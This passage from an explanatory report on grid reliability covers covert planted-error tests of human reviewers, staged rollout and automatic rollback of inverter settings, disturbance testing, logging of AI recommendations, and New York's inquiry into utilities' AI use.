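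A queue of planned changes is more suitable for live tests, because nothing happens until someone releases the change. A utility could proceed as follows:

1. A small team that does no reviewing copies past changes and puts one error in each, such as a misplaced decimal point, an obsolete procedure or a missing step.
2. The team registers each file with the release server, which will refuse to send it to any device even if a reviewer approves it.
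3. An ordinary engineer submits the change with the usual form and risk label.
4. The team records whether the change reaches a reviewer, what the reviewer decides and whether an objection actually stops it.
5. It tells the reviewer about the test immediately afterwards, removes the file and checks that none remain in the queue.

Like a covert test at an airport, the third and fourth steps test r and b as well as d. The block has to be invisible to reviewers. If every planted change were addressed to a nonexistent device, reviewers could learn to recognise the tests without examining the settings.

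The results can mislead in other ways. The team can plant only mistakes it has thought of, and reviewers may start looking for those at the expense of others. Reviewers will probably also pay closer attention than usual if planting raises the share of bad changes from one in 1,000 to one in 50. That is a benefit while the programme lasts, but d may fall again when it ends. The tests themselves can also be flawed. GAO's *Aviation Security* notes that the American agency running the checkpoints found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015. The public version of that report leaves out the test results for security reasons. Utilities would have to protect theirs too, since an attacker could use a list of errors that reviewers miss.

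Planted errors can also show whether a person and a program tend to miss the same things. Suppose an engineer misses 15 of the 60 planted errors and a simulator misses 12. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about three of the same errors (60 × 0.25 × 0.2). If both miss the same nine, the simulator is a much weaker second check than its overall catch rate suggests.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

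No review catches everything, so a utility can limit the harm from what gets through by applying a change to a few devices first. CrowdStrike's faulty rule reached all its customers because the company released such rules without stages. For new settings on 100,000 rooftop inverters of 5 kW each, or 500 MW in total, a staged rollout might work like this:

1. The manufacturer saves the old settings and confirms on a test device that it can restore them.
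2. Engineers decide in advance which measurements will count as failure, for example a rise in unexpected disconnections.
3. The server updates 100 inverters of different models in different areas. If all of them fail, the grid loses only 0.5 MW.
4. For a set period, a program compares them with similar inverters that still have the old settings.
5. If the results are good, the server moves on to 1%, then 10%, then the rest, with a pause at each stage.
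6. If a measurement crosses its limit, the server stops the rollout and restores the old settings without waiting for a person.

Automatic rollback should also work when the server can't reach the device. Each inverter can start a timer when it receives new settings and return to the old ones unless it gets a confirmation within an hour. A similar timer on Rogers's distribution routers might have restored the deleted filter while the engineers couldn't access their own network, although the overloaded core routers might still have needed a restart.

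The choice of measurement matters as much as the mechanism that acts on it. A rollback triggered by Optus's national total of emergency calls would probably not have worked in 2025, because the failure affected only some regions.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners of operational technology that uses AI to decide in advance how far performance may drop before a process returns to conventional control. They also advise defining a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore equipment from a backup.

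If a fault appears in 1% of devices during normal operation, a first group of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that shows it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the fault appears only during a disturbance, even 10,000 devices will look healthy on a calm grid. The chance that a disturbance tests them while engineers are waiting is:

chance of a test = 1 − e^(−disturbances per year × years of waiting)

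If two suitable disturbances occur each year, a two-week stage has about a 7% chance of including one, and engineers would have to wait 18 months for a 95% chance. Spreading the first group over several regions helps, because a local voltage dip may then reach some of the devices. Rollback also helps little once the disturbance arrives. South Australia lost its wind generation in less than seven seconds in 2016, so restoring the old settings afterwards would have helped only in later storms.

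### Creating the disturbance

Engineers have to create the disturbance themselves to test settings like these. In a laboratory, they can connect a real inverter to a power supply that reproduces voltage dips and frequency changes, including those recorded in past blackouts. A single dip would not have exposed the South Australian setting.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar sequence for AI systems. Owners start with simple tests on dedicated equipment, then run realistic hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a real device responds to a simulated process. They try the system in production only after both kinds of test.

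Engineers can also inject a fault signal into installed equipment. If they simulate a drop in frequency at a governor's input and the machine adds only a tenth of the power it should, somebody has probably misplaced a decimal point in the droop setting. For a protective relay, technicians can disconnect the trip output, feed in the currents and voltages of a fault, and check whether the relay gives the right command. The relay can't trip the breaker while its output is disconnected, so someone should verify that the technicians reconnected it after the test.

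These tests find wrong responses to disturbances that engineers have chosen. They reveal much less about how thousands of devices will affect one another, so the utility still needs a simulation of the wider grid, preferably with a model of the device that matches its behaviour in the laboratory. The utility should also occasionally test a deliberately bad setting, because the tests are too easy if it passes.

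### What an AI system read and did

After a failure, investigators need to know what the software recommended and what information the reviewer had. The expert whom Wilden cited in October 2026 thought most utilities could not reconstruct this for an AI system. This is one person's judgement, but there are good reasons to take it seriously.

A copy of the software is not enough to reproduce an AI system's decision. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that the system's behaviour also depends on its data, configuration and policies, and that the model may not give the same result twice. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so an investigator who repeats the question may get a different answer. The data may also have changed. If someone corrected a line rating the day after an accident, running the program again would produce a sensible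 plan and hide the cause.

The utility therefore has to save the evidence when the decision is made. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI systems with timestamps, and to give each system its own identity in the log so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff. To test the review as well, the utility should also record the model version and settings version, what the reviewer's screen displayed, how long the review took, the decision and its outcome. This record would show what the system read and did, but not necessarily why, which remains difficult to explain for many kinds of AI.

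New York's regulators have begun to ask utilities for this sort of information. The Public Service Commission's order of 17 September 2026 opened an inquiry, which Walton's headline called an audit, but did not report any results. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until 16 November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures. The commission will compare these with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must then report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

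The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as decisions, so a utility can't leave out a tool just because a person makes the final decision. Most of the uses described so far do not directly involve live control. Consolidated Edison uses AI in customer service and inspections, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. The regulators' concerns include fabricated output, configuration errors and cyberattacks.

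An inventory will show where utilities use AI, but not whether anyone catches its mistakes. The commission could learn that by also asking each utility how many errors it has planted in its reviews and how many of those its staff caught.

### Who pays, and which reviews could go

If reviewers spend 80 hours a week on changes, at an assumed cost of $100 an hour, a utility pays about $416,000 a year for review. Planting 60 errors to test whether reviewers catch them would add only $9,000, if each error took an hour to prepare and half an hour to review.

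Regulated utilities can often recover such costs from customers if the regulator agrees they are reasonable. A manufacturer pays for its own tests and may pass the cost on in its prices. But much of the damage from a blackout falls on customers who had no part in the decision, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on review. Remote updates worsen this problem because a network company may have to examine files from dozens of manufacturers. It could charge a fee for each submission, but manufacturers might then combine many changes in one file, making mistakes harder to find.

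A utility can decide which reviews to keep by giving the same planted errors to every step and counting what each one catches that the others miss. In this invented example, the three steps together catch 53 of 60 errors:

| Review step | Hours a year | Errors caught | Caught by no other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated range check | 20 | 30 | 8 |
| Engineer's review | 4,160 | 45 | 23 |
| Manager's signature | 500 | 6 | 0 |

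The manager's signature is the obvious candidate for removal. It was the only step to catch a harmful change in 0 of 60 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, so a utility might keep it for changes that could black out a city. The manager may also have authority that the engineer lacks, in which case the signature contributes to b even though it adds nothing to d. For ordinary changes, the utility could drop the signature for a trial period, give the 500 hours to the engineers and run a similar test. If the engineers had been relying on the manager to catch what they missed, their own score might improve.
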